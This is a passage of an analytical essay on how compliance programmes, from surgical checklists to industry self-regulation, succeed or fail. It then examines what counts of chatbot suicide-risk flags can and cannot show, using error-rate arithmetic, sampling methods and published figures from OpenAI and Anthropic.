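The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items. The surgical team confirms them aloud at three points: before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Some items concern physical safeguards, such as giving antibiotics in the hour before the incision, and others concern communication, such as having everyone in the room introduce themselves by name and role.

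Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, including large ones in Seattle and London and a district hospital in Ifakara, Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The hospitals had a lot of help. Each had a local investigator to lead the project and a full-time data collector. The researchers also visited every site and told the investigator where the hospital's care had fallen short.

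The study had no control group, but the researchers kept it under a year so that gradual improvements in surgery could not explain much of the change. Only about 90 patients died in the two periods together, and in the four hospitals in high-income countries the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The staff also knew they were being studied, and people often work better when they think someone is watching (the Hawthorne effect). Having a data collector in the operating room made no difference to the result, but staff can feel watched even when no data collector is present.

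The researchers also noted whether each patient received six specific safety steps. These notes are the closest thing in the study to a log, and readers can compare them with the results at each hospital.

| Hospital | All six steps, before | All six steps, after | Complications, before | Complications, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 94% | 11.6% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 4% | 55% | 7.8% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 31% | 51% | 13.5% | 9.7% |
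| 4 | 67% | 64% | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 21.4% | 5.5% |
| 6 | 1% | 18% | 10.1% | 9.7% |
| 7 | 47% | 92% | 12.4% | 8.0% |
| 8 | 0% | 52% | 6.1% | 3.6% |

The two largest falls in complications came at hospitals 1 and 5, where the all-or-nothing score for completing the safety checks did not change. Hospital 5 scored zero in both periods, but for different reasons. In the first period, its staff never confirmed the patient's identity aloud or completed a sponge count. In the second, they did both for most patients but never recorded the required check of the patient's airway. The hospital's correct use of antibiotics rose from 30% to 96%, and infections of the surgical wound fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The score did not reflect the improvement in antibiotic use, which was probably the change that mattered most. The fall in complications at hospital 1 may be due to the introductions and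 briefings, which the researchers could not measure, or to chance.

### The same idea across Ontario

From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly the share of operations in which they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months before each hospital adopted its checklist with three months afterwards. The study covered 101 hospitals, which performed 109,341 procedures before adoption and 106,370 after.

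The province's hospitals said they used the checklist in 92% of operations in the first quarter of reporting and in at least 98% after that. The rate of death in hospital or within 30 days, adjusted for differences between patients, went from 0.71% to 0.65%. The complication rate went from 3.86% to 3.82%.

The odds of dying fell by 9%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, so the fall could be chance. The checklist may still have saved lives. If the fall was real, it amounts to about 60 fewer deaths across the province in three months.

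But the interval is hard to reconcile with the eight-hospital study if the hospitals' own records are right. If the checklist cuts deaths by 47% whenever a team performs it, as the fall from 1.5% to 0.8% implies, then performing it in 98% of operations should cut deaths by about 46%. Even the fall of about a third in the high-income hospitals would imply a cut of 33%. Both figures lie well outside the interval. Either the checklist reduced deaths less in Ontario than the earlier study suggested, or teams performed it much less often than the hospitals reported.

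### Why the results differ

The hospitals' records deserve some suspicion. A checklist coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, typically decides whether a team has completed the checklist, and a team can complete it without paying much attention. In an editorial, Lucian Leape, a patient-safety expert at Harvard, doubted the near-perfect figures, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Urbach and his co-authors cite a Dutch hospital that made the checklist mandatory, where teams fully completed it in only 39% of operations. A 47% cut in deaths in 39% of operations would lower deaths overall by about 18%, which is just inside Ontario's interval, so the whole disagreement could be due to teams ticking off checks they didn't perform.

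At the Dutch hospital, completing the checklist was also linked to fewer deaths, but probably because teams skipped it in emergencies, which left the sickest patients in the group without one. Compared with the period before the checklist was introduced, the odds of death were 77% lower for patients whose teams completed it and 57% higher for patients whose teams did not complete it at all. That increase suggests the groups had different patients, because leaving a form blank should not make an operation more dangerous than it was before the form existed.

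The same doubt applies to other comparisons of users with non-users. *Compliance with the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist*, a survey of 172 Ethiopian health facilities, links checklist use to fewer deaths, but facilities that use a checklist may also have better staff and equipment. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* reports that mortality fell over time with a heart-surgery checklist, but checklist use was not randomly assigned there either.

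Ontario's hospitals may also have performed the checklist but introduced it badly. The province did not require team training, whereas most other studies with large effects combined the checklist with extensive training or used a longer one that covered the whole hospital stay. However, 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some kind of educational programme, and the early adopters, presumably the keener ones, did no better than the rest. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 checklist studies, includes an American study in which mortality went from 0.9% to 1.0% despite team training, monitoring and coaching.

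The early results may have exaggerated the checklist's benefit. A hospital that has had an unusually bad few months tends to do better in the next few, with or without a checklist, which statisticians call regression to the mean. If hospitals adopt a checklist after a bad spell, and researchers publish mainly when results improve, most published studies will show success. Of 101 hospitals in Ontario, six had significantly fewer complications after adopting the checklist and three had significantly more. Chance alone would produce about five significant changes among that many hospitals, so any of the six could have published an impressive result that was due only to chance.

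Regression to the mean is a weaker objection to the eight-hospital study. The researchers chose the hospitals for geographical spread, complications fell at all eight, and the overall result held when any one of them was excluded. Bad luck may partly explain Hospital 5's starting complication rate of 21.4%, but it does not explain the rise in antibiotic use there.

Urbach and his co-authors complained that nobody had tested the checklist in a randomised trial. Haugen and colleagues published one from Norway in 2015, in which five surgical specialties adopted the checklist in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could be chance. The trial is good evidence that checklists have some effect, although the staff knew when they were using one. The most plausible conclusion is that a properly performed checklist prevents complications but saves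 fewer lives than the first study suggested, and that Ontario's 98% overstated how often teams performed it properly.

Almost all of Ontario's large community hospitals reported 99% or 100% compliance, so neither patients nor the ministry could tell from the public figures whether a hospital had changed its practice or only its paperwork.

### A chemical industry code without penalties

Pollution is a harder case than surgery. Everyone in an operating room wants the patient to live, but a company pays to reduce its pollution while other people get most of the benefit. After a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the public grew hostile to the whole chemical industry, and in 1989 the industry's main American trade association created a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt six codes containing over 100 management practices.

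The codes specified activities, not results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste but set no amount, so a company could in principle meet it by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. Nobody outside the company had to verify it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time of the study the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

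King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, checked the programme against the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database of factory emissions. They covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol, and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size and type.

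Firms that joined Responsible Care polluted more than similar firms that did not. After joining, they improved no faster than those firms, and in some analyses they improved more slowly. The slower improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, but few firms joined or left during the period, so this comparison rested on few cases. The evidence that the programme failed to speed up improvement is therefore stronger than the evidence that it slowed it.

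Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly 50% over the decade. A member could truthfully have announced a large reduction and mistakenly credited Responsible Care, and only a comparison with non-members would expose the mistake. Dirty plants also tended to improve the following year, perhaps because a plant with an accidental release one year is unlikely to have another the next. King and Lenox adjusted for this. Otherwise the programme would have looked better than it was, since its members started out dirtier.

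Companies supply the inventory's figures themselves, and careful members may have reported more of their emissions than non-members did. King and Lenox also measured only one kind of harm. The economists Gamper-Rabindran and Finger later studied data from 1988 to 2001 and found that Responsible Care plants polluted about 16% more than comparable plants, but that the programme reduced industrial accidents by 69%. An explosion is expensive for the plant's owner, whereas steady emissions mostly harm the neighbours, which may be why the same codes reduced accidents but not pollution.

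The industry eventually changed the programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), industry spokesman Terry Yosie replies that a new management system has replaced the old codes and that a new security programme includes third-party verification. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King says a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping the programme improve.

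### Harassment programmes and firms that police themselves

In *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs* (2019), Dobbin and Kalev tracked the number of women managers at 805 companies over 32 years to see what happened after employers introduced harassment training and the grievance procedures that judges had come to trust. Harassment is hard to count directly because so many victims never report it. But women often quit after being harassed, so a programme that reduces harassment should be followed by a rise in the number of women managers.

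The number of women managers fell after employers introduced grievance procedures. It also fell after training for ordinary employees, which lists forbidden behaviour and treats the men in the room as potential offenders. It rose after training for managers, which teaches them to spot trouble and step in. The paper links the fall after grievance procedures to surveys in which women who complained often met retaliation and rarely got satisfaction.

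The outcome measure is indirect because women join or leave management for many reasons. Companies also chose when to start a programme, so one with a growing harassment problem might have set up a grievance procedure and lost women managers anyway. But such timing would not easily explain why manager training had the opposite result from employee training. A record of either kind of training would show only that it had taken place.

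Government attention seems to affect whether firms keep promises to police themselves. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had committed to auditing their own compliance. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and also if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a poor compliance history were significantly less likely to follow through.

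Regulators do not choose which facilities to watch at random, so the effect of surveillance may partly reflect differences between the facilities. The finding about poor compliers is still a problem for anyone hoping to reform bad firms through self-regulation. strategy+business' *The Benefit of Self-Regulation Policies* reports that an earlier paper by the same two researchers found a similar pattern, in which self-policing helped firms with good records but was unlikely to help those with a history of violations.

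### Random inspections in California

One study avoids most of these selection problems because California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections in dangerous industries at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but that the agency had not picked.

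Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, or put firms out of business. Because the agency chose at random which workplaces to inspect, neither regression to the mean nor a general improvement in safety can explain the difference.

The researchers counted injuries using workers' compensation claims, which employers can discourage and might discourage more after an inspection. But minor injuries would be easier to hide than serious ones, and costs fell more than the number of claims, which suggests that serious injuries declined too. Because the experiment tested inspections as a whole, it cannot separate the effect of the inspector's advice from the effect of fearing a fine.

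Evidence on companies' internal systems is less dramatic. In a review of it, *Compliance Management Systems* (2021), Coglianese and Nash concluded that firms with certain types of system have fewer violations and manage risk better, but that the effects are rather modest. They add that compliance in a large organisation also depends on managers' attitudes, the organisation's culture and its information technology. Firms with conscientious managers are more likely to build a good system, so part of even this modest effect may be due to the managers.

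### Conditions that separate success from failure

Outside surveillance has the best support. It improved results in a randomised experiment in California, and Short and Toffel found that it helped in a different field, using a different method. King and Lenox offer a looser comparison with the American nuclear power industry, whose self-regulation the scholar Joseph Rees judged highly successful. The industry's own institute could pass its findings to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Surveillance was more limited in Ontario, where the ministry collected figures from every hospital but the hospitals supplied them, so the public saw only the hospitals' own account of what happened in the operating room.

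The evidence that penalties make compliance programmes work is weaker than it looks. Responsible Care had no penalties and failed to reduce pollution faster, while the nuclear industry had penalties and did well, but the industries differ in many other ways, including that nuclear power had fewer companies and less competition. California's inspectors could issue fines, but nobody tested inspections that carried no risk of a fine. Short and Toffel found that firms kept their commitments more often when they had made them without an explicit threat. Perhaps a firm that signs up to escape a particular penalty loses interest once the danger has passed, but still responds to the ongoing possibility of an inspection. That would reconcile the results, but no study here tested it directly.

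Several studies suggest that a programme works better if the people doing the work take part in it. Local staff led the project in all eight of the checklist hospitals, and training managers to intervene had better results than giving employees a list of prohibitions. However, none of these studies isolated the effect of involvement. In the American hospital study, deaths did not fall despite coaching, which counts against any simple version of the claim.

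Finding out whether a programme works requires an outcome measure that the firm does not control. The studies provide little evidence on whether such a measure also makes the programme work. The Toxic Release Inventory covered members and non-members of Responsible Care alike, and members improved no faster. Emissions fell steeply across the industry once the inventory began, but there was no comparison group without an inventory. The agreements with hiring goals that Krieger and her co-authors praised offer some evidence that measurement can help, since employers had to answer for the result. To improve results, public measurement may need somebody with the power to act on it.

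Companies also have more control over some results than others. They write the entries in the emissions inventory and can influence injury claims, but a death after surgery would be much harder to hide.

### What carries over to software

One of the main explanations for Ontario's result is that a nurse can tick an item the team has not carried out. Software can remove this problem, because the program that displays a chatbot's crisis referral can also write the log entry. A 99% delivery rate then probably means that 99% of the referrals appeared. If users' outcomes still did not improve, the operator could not blame careless staff. Either the trigger would be missing the people at risk, or the message would not be helping them.

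Reliable delivery matters most when a step works without anyone's cooperation. Earlier trials had already shown that antibiotics prevent infections, and a dose given on time protects even an unconscious patient. A referral shown to Dana, the invented user in the earlier example, works only if she acts on it. That makes it more like the spoken parts of the surgical checklist, which may achieve very little when people recite them without paying attention. The surgical team also includes trained people who can stop an operation when an answer worries them, but Dana's conversation has nobody in that role unless the operator employs someone to review conversations.

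The finding about surveillance probably carries over to AI, because it concerns how companies respond to inspectors rather than how machines follow rules, but the size of the effect may differ. A factory inspector who finds an unguarded saw makes one workplace safer, whereas an inspector who finds a gap in a chatbot's trigger could prompt a correction that reaches every user the same day. The next update could also undo that correction, so a single inspection might have a larger but shorter-lived effect.

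Chatbot operators could produce better evidence than the hospitals did. Haynes and his co-authors did not randomise operating rooms because staff would have carried the checklist's habits from one room to another. An operator can randomly assign users to different versions of a referral with little risk that one version will affect users who are shown another.

Deaths would still be hard to study because they are rare. The precision of a comparison depends mainly on the number of deaths, and Ontario had more than 1,400 across its two periods. At roughly the American suicide rate of 14 per 100,000 people a year, matching that number would take more than five million users in each group for a year, and a way to link accounts to death records. The largest operators have enough users for this, but operators of most companion chatbots would have to measure a more common outcome, such as contact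 with a crisis service.

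## What a count of safety triggers can and cannot show

Comparing how often different groups of users contact a crisis service takes months and requires some way of learning who made contact. Operators can much more easily count how often their software classified a conversation as risky, and most published figures about chatbots and suicide depend on this kind of classification.

### How a conversation gets a flag

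A safety trigger usually contains a classifier, a model that reads a piece of text and scores how likely it is to express suicidal thoughts. The operator sets a threshold, and any text that scores above it gets a flag, which starts a response. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* explains that in its chatbot, Claude, the response is a banner that directs the user to helplines.

The operator's choices affect the number of flags. A lower threshold catches more risky conversations but also more harmless ones. The count also depends on how the operator defines a risky conversation. Anthropic's classifier flags fictional scenarios about suicide as well as users who may be suicidal themselves. Flagging a novelist who writes such a scenario is correct under that policy, but she would be a false positive in a count of people at risk.

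Some developers check flagged messages a second time. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector built at the digital health company Sword Health. A lightweight classifier reads each message together with the conversation before it. A slower reasoning model then re-examines whatever the classifier flags, to exclude figures of speech and memories of past crises.

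### Risk that builds over many messages

A classifier that reads one message at a time can miss a risk that no single message reveals. Suppose Dana, the invented user from earlier, mentions on Monday that her sister has taken the cat. On Wednesday she writes that she has finally sorted out her papers, and on Friday she says she feels calm for the first time in months. Each message would probably get a low score, but a friend who had heard all three might be alarmed.

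*SuiChat-CN* (2026), a test of language models on Chinese group chats, found that the most serious cases were especially hard to recognise early. Models missed most cases involving a suicide attempt when they saw only the first part of a conversation, and improved substantially only after seeing most of it. They could easily dismiss irrelevant conversations after the first 30%. People may write differently to a chatbot than to a group, so the delay could be shorter or longer in a companion app.

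The Sword Health detector had a sensitivity of 92% when judged on whole conversations and 57% when judged on individual messages. It read the earlier messages in both cases, so missing context doesn't explain the gap. Late flags explain part of it. In 264 risky conversations, the detector's first flag came at the same message as the psychologists' in 55% of cases, earlier in 2% and later in 35%, and it never flagged the remaining 8%. A late flag counts as a miss for the messages before it, although the user still gets a response. How much the delay matters depends on what the chatbot writes in the meantime.

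Message-level scores are still a reasonable gauge of a chatbot's general behaviour. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) used a language model to score chatbot replies one exchange at a time, and the average scores closely tracked scores for the full conversations. But a trigger must catch the particular conversation that is going wrong, and the average score for Dana's three messages would be as low as the score for each one.

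Risk can also build across separate conversations. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* listed long conversations among the situations where its safeguards could fall short. The company has since added "safety summaries", which *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes as short factual notes about earlier worrying exchanges. ChatGPT can use them for a limited time when a later conversation raises a serious concern. The summaries should improve detection, but they also make counts from different years harder to compare, since the same words could now lead to a different judgement.

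A count of flagged messages also doesn't show how many people were involved. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) looked for psychological risk factors in 6,237 chatbot replies from 705 conversations. A factor detected in one reply was more likely than usual to appear in the next, and different factors tended to appear together. Flagged messages will therefore be concentrated in a few conversations. By OpenAI's account, Adam Raine alone received more than 100 directions to seek help. A total that included them would look the same as if more than 100 people had each received one.

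### Three unknowns and one number

Suppose an operator counts conversations and gives each at most one flag. Then

flags = sensitivity × risky conversations + false-positive rate × harmless conversations

The operator knows the total number of conversations, so subtracting the number of risky ones gives the number of harmless ones. That leaves three unknowns: the sensitivity, the false-positive rate and the number of risky conversations. A single published count cannot determine all three.

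The table works through four invented cases, each with 1,000,000 conversations.

| Case | Risky conversations | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Total flags | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Starting point | 2,000 | 60% | 0.5% | 1,200 | 4,990 | 6,190 | 800 |
| B. Risk doubles | 4,000 | 60% | 0.5% | 2,400 | 4,980 | 7,380 | 1,600 |
| C. Detection worsens | 2,000 | 30% | 0.5% | 600 | 4,990 | 5,590 | 1,400 |
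| D. Lower threshold | 2,000 | 90% | 2% | 1,800 | 19,960 | 21,760 | 200 |

The count rises in case B because more users are in danger, and in case D because the trigger catches more of the users in danger. A reader who took every rise as bad news would badly misread D, where flags more than triple and missed cases fall by three-quarters. In case C, the count falls by 10%, which the operator could present as progress, even though 600 more risky conversations go unnoticed.

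The changes in B and C are small because about four-fifths of the flags in case A are false. Harmless conversations outnumber risky ones by 499 to 1, so even if the trigger wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in 200, false flags far outnumber correct ones. The total therefore mostly measures how often the trigger makes mistakes. Doubling the number of people in danger increases it by only 19%, and an ordinary change in what users talk about, such as one prompted by a popular television drama about suicide, could easily have a larger effect.

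The count can also stay almost the same when the operator misses far more risky conversations. With 4,000 risky conversations, a sensitivity of 30% and the same false-positive rate, the operator would report 6,180 flags, ten fewer than in case A, but would miss 2,800 risky conversations instead of 800. California's referral count under SB 243 has all these ambiguities, even if every flag leads to exactly one referral.

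In Case D, the operator catches 600 more risky conversations but also flags about 15,000 more harmless ones, which the count of missed cases does not include. Some of those users will be annoyed, and some may learn to ignore the message before they need it. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much a referral helps someone at risk and how much an unnecessary one harms everyone else, and the formula includes neither.

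Test results can overstate how well a detector will perform in a live product. In the Sword Health test, 92% of the conversations that the detector flagged were risky, but about two-thirds of all the conversations in the test were risky. The detector also flagged 15% of the safe ones. At those rates, a million conversations like those in case A would produce 1,840 correct flags and 149,700 false ones, so about 1% of flags would be right. The real figure would probably be better, because the safe conversations in the test came from stories about mental health, which are harder to tell apart from risky conversations than requests for recipes are.

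### When looking harder makes the numbers worse

Hospitals have the same problem with venous thromboembolism, a blood clot that forms in a vein and can travel to the lungs. An American quality measure compared hospitals by how many of their surgical patients had one. *Evaluation of surveillance bias* (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2013) found that hospitals that did more imaging for clots also recorded more of them. HealthDay's *Surveillance Bias Noted in VTE Measurement* reports that the study covered 954,926 discharges from 2,786 hospitals. MDedge's *VTE rate does not accurately measure quality care* reports 5.0 clots per 1,000 discharges at the hospitals that did the least imaging and 13.5 at those that did the most.

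Statisticians call this surveillance bias. Some of the difference may instead come from clots leading to scans, since doctors order scans for patients with symptoms. But hospitals with higher quality scores gave preventive treatment more often and still had worse clot rates after adjustment for their patients' risk. Anyone choosing a hospital by its clot rate could have ended up at a worse one.

A review of patients with severe brain injuries, *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury*, found a similar pattern. Doctors found clots in 5.5% of patients when they scanned only for a clinical reason, 15.1% when they scanned on the seventh day of admission, and 20.7% when they scanned twice a week. The two higher figures each come from a single group of patients, so other differences between hospitals could have contributed. The review also reports that routine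 screening finds more clots in the deep veins without a matching fall in clots that reach the lungs.

Counts of more severe events may depend less on how hard people look for them. *Risk of Clinically Relevant Venous Thromboembolism in Critically Ill Patients With COVID-19* compared 16 studies and found that those with more CT scans reported many more lung clots overall, but not significantly more clots outside the smallest branches of the lung's arteries. This suggests that doctors notice the larger clots even when they order fewer scans, though 16 studies could be too few to detect a modest relationship.

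An operator that searched carefully for indirect signs of distress would be like the hospital that scanned twice a week. A public ranking by number of flags would make its product look like the most dangerous on the market, while an operator that barely searched would look safe. OpenAI was once unintentionally in that second position. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and the company did not see how many disturbing conversations its users were having. Any count of suicidal conversations from that period would have been close to zero.

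### Estimating the missed cases

An operator can estimate the unknowns by having people read conversations, and the flagged ones are easier to check. If clinicians read a random 1,000 of the 6,190 flagged conversations in case A, they should judge about 194 to be risky, which implies about 1,200 correct flags in total. This gives an estimate of the false positives, but 1,200 correct flags could be 60% of 2,000 risky conversations or 30% of 4,000. To find out which, someone has to read conversations that the trigger did not flag.

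In Case A, the trigger did not flag 993,810 cases, and 800 of them are risky. A random sample of 10,000 of these unflagged cases should contain about eight risky ones. Each sampled case represents about 99 unflagged cases, so finding eight gives the correct estimate of roughly 800. But chance has a large effect on a count this small. Finding eight is compatible with anything from about 340 to 1,570 missed cases overall (a 95% confidence interval), so the trigger's sensitivity could be as low as 43% or as high as 78%.

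That range is too wide to catch even a serious decline. In case C, where sensitivity has halved, the sample should contain about 14 risky conversations. This gives a range of roughly 760 to 2,340, which overlaps heavily with the range for case A. Reading 100,000 conversations would narrow the range in case A to between 630 and 990, but strangers would read ten times as many private conversations, nearly all of them harmless.

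Stratified sampling uses the classifier's scores to make the reading more efficient. The operator groups the unflagged conversations by score, reads a larger share of the groups likely to contain missed cases, and weights each group's results by its size. Suppose 600 of the 800 missed cases are among the 50,000 conversations that scored just below the threshold. Reading about 2,800 of those conversations and 7,200 of the rest would shrink the margin of error by about a third. Getting the same reduction with a simple random sample would require more than doubling its size. The gain is limited because the other 200 missed cases are spread across 940,000 conversations. The operator still has to sample this low-scoring group because those 200 are likely to be the indirect cases, such as Dana's, which it understands least.

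Clinicians also make errors when they read conversations, and these errors matter more when risky conversations are rare. If clinicians wrongly judged one harmless conversation in 1,000 to be risky, the sample of 10,000 would contain about ten false cases in addition to the eight real ones, and the estimate would rise from 800 to nearly 1,800. A second clinician should therefore reread every conversation that the first one marks as risky, along with some of the others.

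Clinicians do not always agree on what counts as risky. Five psychologists labelled the 662 conversations in the Sword Health study, and their agreement on risk, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.79 for whole conversations and 0.60 for individual messages. They agreed less about how well the chatbot responded, with a score of 0.43 on whether it had offered help in proportion to the risk. Estimates of how many conversations are risky may therefore be more reliable than ratings of how well a chatbot handled them.

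The rule for combining labels can change the result too. Areias and colleagues treated a conversation as risky if at least one clinician did. When they required a majority instead, the results for self-harm hardly changed, but the share of flags for threats to other people that counted as correct fell from 84% to 55%, even though the detector's decisions were the same. A report of an error rate therefore needs to state the labelling rule.

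*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) used a procedure that others could copy. After training together, one psychologist and two counsellors or therapists independently rated each of 90 simulated conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced it. Conversations stopped at 20 turns or 4,000 words to limit how much the raters had to read, so the procedure would need changes for longer conversations, such as those of users who talk to a companion chatbot all night.

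Capture-recapture is an alternative that needs less reading. Ecologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake, by marking one catch, releasing it and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. An operator would run two independent detectors and have clinicians confirm what each one found. Then

risky conversations ≈ found by first detector × found by second detector ÷ found by both

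Suppose the existing trigger correctly flags 1,200 conversations, a second detector finds 500, and 300 are on both lists. The trigger caught 300 of the second detector's 500, or 60%, so the total should be about 1,200 ÷ 0.6 = 2,000, which means the trigger missed about 800.

The estimate depends heavily on the two classifiers detecting cases independently. Classifiers trained on similar examples will both find the user who writes "I want to die" and both miss the one who gives away a cat. This agreement can make a trigger look better than it is. If the overlap were 450 instead of 300, the formula would give a total of 1,333 cases and only 133 missed, even if the true number missed were still 800.

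Reports from people could be a better second source than another classifier. Anthropic has procedures for safety concerns it learns about outside its automated detection, such as through user reports or third-party referrals. These reports are not fully independent either, because a relative may be more likely to write in after a conversation in which no banner appeared, which would make the formula overstate the number of missed cases. An operator that used both methods could at least see whether they produced similar estimates.

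### What AI companies have published

The most useful figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). It estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the 0.15% rate had stayed the same, that would be about 1.35 million people a week.

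These figures give only a rough idea of the number of risky conversations. OpenAI warned that they could change materially as its methods improved, and it did not publish the error rates of the system behind them. Suppose that 0.15% is the share of users the system flagged, and that it catches 60% of true cases. The true share would be 0.23% if the system wrongly flagged 0.01% of the other users, and 0.08% if it wrongly flagged 0.1% of them. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in a footnote, comparing it to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The estimate for users also covers only explicit signs, so it would leave out Dana's three messages however well the system worked.

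In the same release, OpenAI reported results from a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. An automated grader judged 91% of the new model's responses to comply with OpenAI's policy, up from 77% for the previous version, so failures fell by about 60%. The 9% failure rate cannot be applied to the 1.35 million users, because OpenAI chose hard cases for the test, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* states that the error rates do not represent average traffic. OpenAI also estimated a 65% fall in responses that did not fully comply in real use, but it did not give the starting rate, so the fall could have been from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%.

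Clinicians who rated such responses for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. An improvement in compliance from 77% to 91% is large, but given this disagreement, a different clinician would fail some of the responses graded as compliant.

*Moral hazard*, an opinion article in DT Next, criticised the release for omitting historical comparisons that would show whether users' mental health risks had changed. Such a comparison would have been useful only if OpenAI had searched in the same way in both periods. OpenAI could still make one by running its current detector on a sample of old conversations, if it has kept them.

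Anthropic's December 2025 figures cover only how its models responded. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages involving clear risk, but in only 86% of longer test conversations. For the older Opus 4.1, the figures were 97.2% and 56%, so testing on single messages alone would have missed most of the difference between the two models. Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.5 refused 0.075% of harmless requests. This is the rate at which the model declined to answer, not the false-positive rate of the classifier that displays the banner, which is a separate system.

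OpenAI's later releases have not updated the prevalence estimates. Its May 2026 post on context reported that safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% when the risk emerged across several conversations. The post again gave no starting rate, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, which would have very different consequences for users.

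In October 2026 OpenAI published its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), users took a break or left within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared. Many conversations end within any given five minutes, so measuring the reminder's effect requires a comparison with similar conversations that had no reminder.

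Two other recent figures, neither about suicide, are totals published without the information needed to interpret them. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearinghouse for child exploitation in the first half of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes a post in which OpenAI announced more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, with no breakdown and no figure for an earlier quarter. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027 that will include what it calls relevant data.

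| Release | Main figures | What they help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | 0.15% of weekly users, 0.05% of messages | Number of risky conversations, with unknown error |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | 91% of test responses compliant, up from 77% | None of the three unknowns; response quality on hard cases |
| Anthropic, December 2025 | 98.6% on single messages, 86% in conversations | None of the three unknowns; response quality in tests |
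| OpenAI, February 2026 | More than 900 million weekly users | None of the three unknowns; a denominator for the user estimate |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Safe responses up 50% and 39% | None of the three unknowns; relative improvement in tests |
| Geo News, October 2026 | Breaks after nearly half of reminders | None of the three unknowns; what users did after a reminder |
| Bot Mutiny, October 2026 | More than 200 police referrals | None of the three unknowns; number of actions taken |

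None of these releases gives the sensitivity or false-positive rate of a live trigger, although OpenAI probably has some of the data. Its Trusted Contact feature lets adults name someone for ChatGPT to alert if they seem to be in serious danger. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that trained staff review each automated flag before the alert goes out. The share of flags they confirm would show roughly how many are correct, but OpenAI published no counts at launch.

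The number of alerts may also depend on how many reviewers the company employs. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review. If a backlog delays or prevents alerts, hiring more reviewers will raise the count even when no more users are in danger.

Reviewers who see only flagged conversations cannot find the missed cases. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* noted that the company had not disclosed how often its systems fail to alert parents. The institute's testers later received no alerts on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, according to its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after parents link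 an account.

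## Whether telling users they are talking to a machine reduces harm

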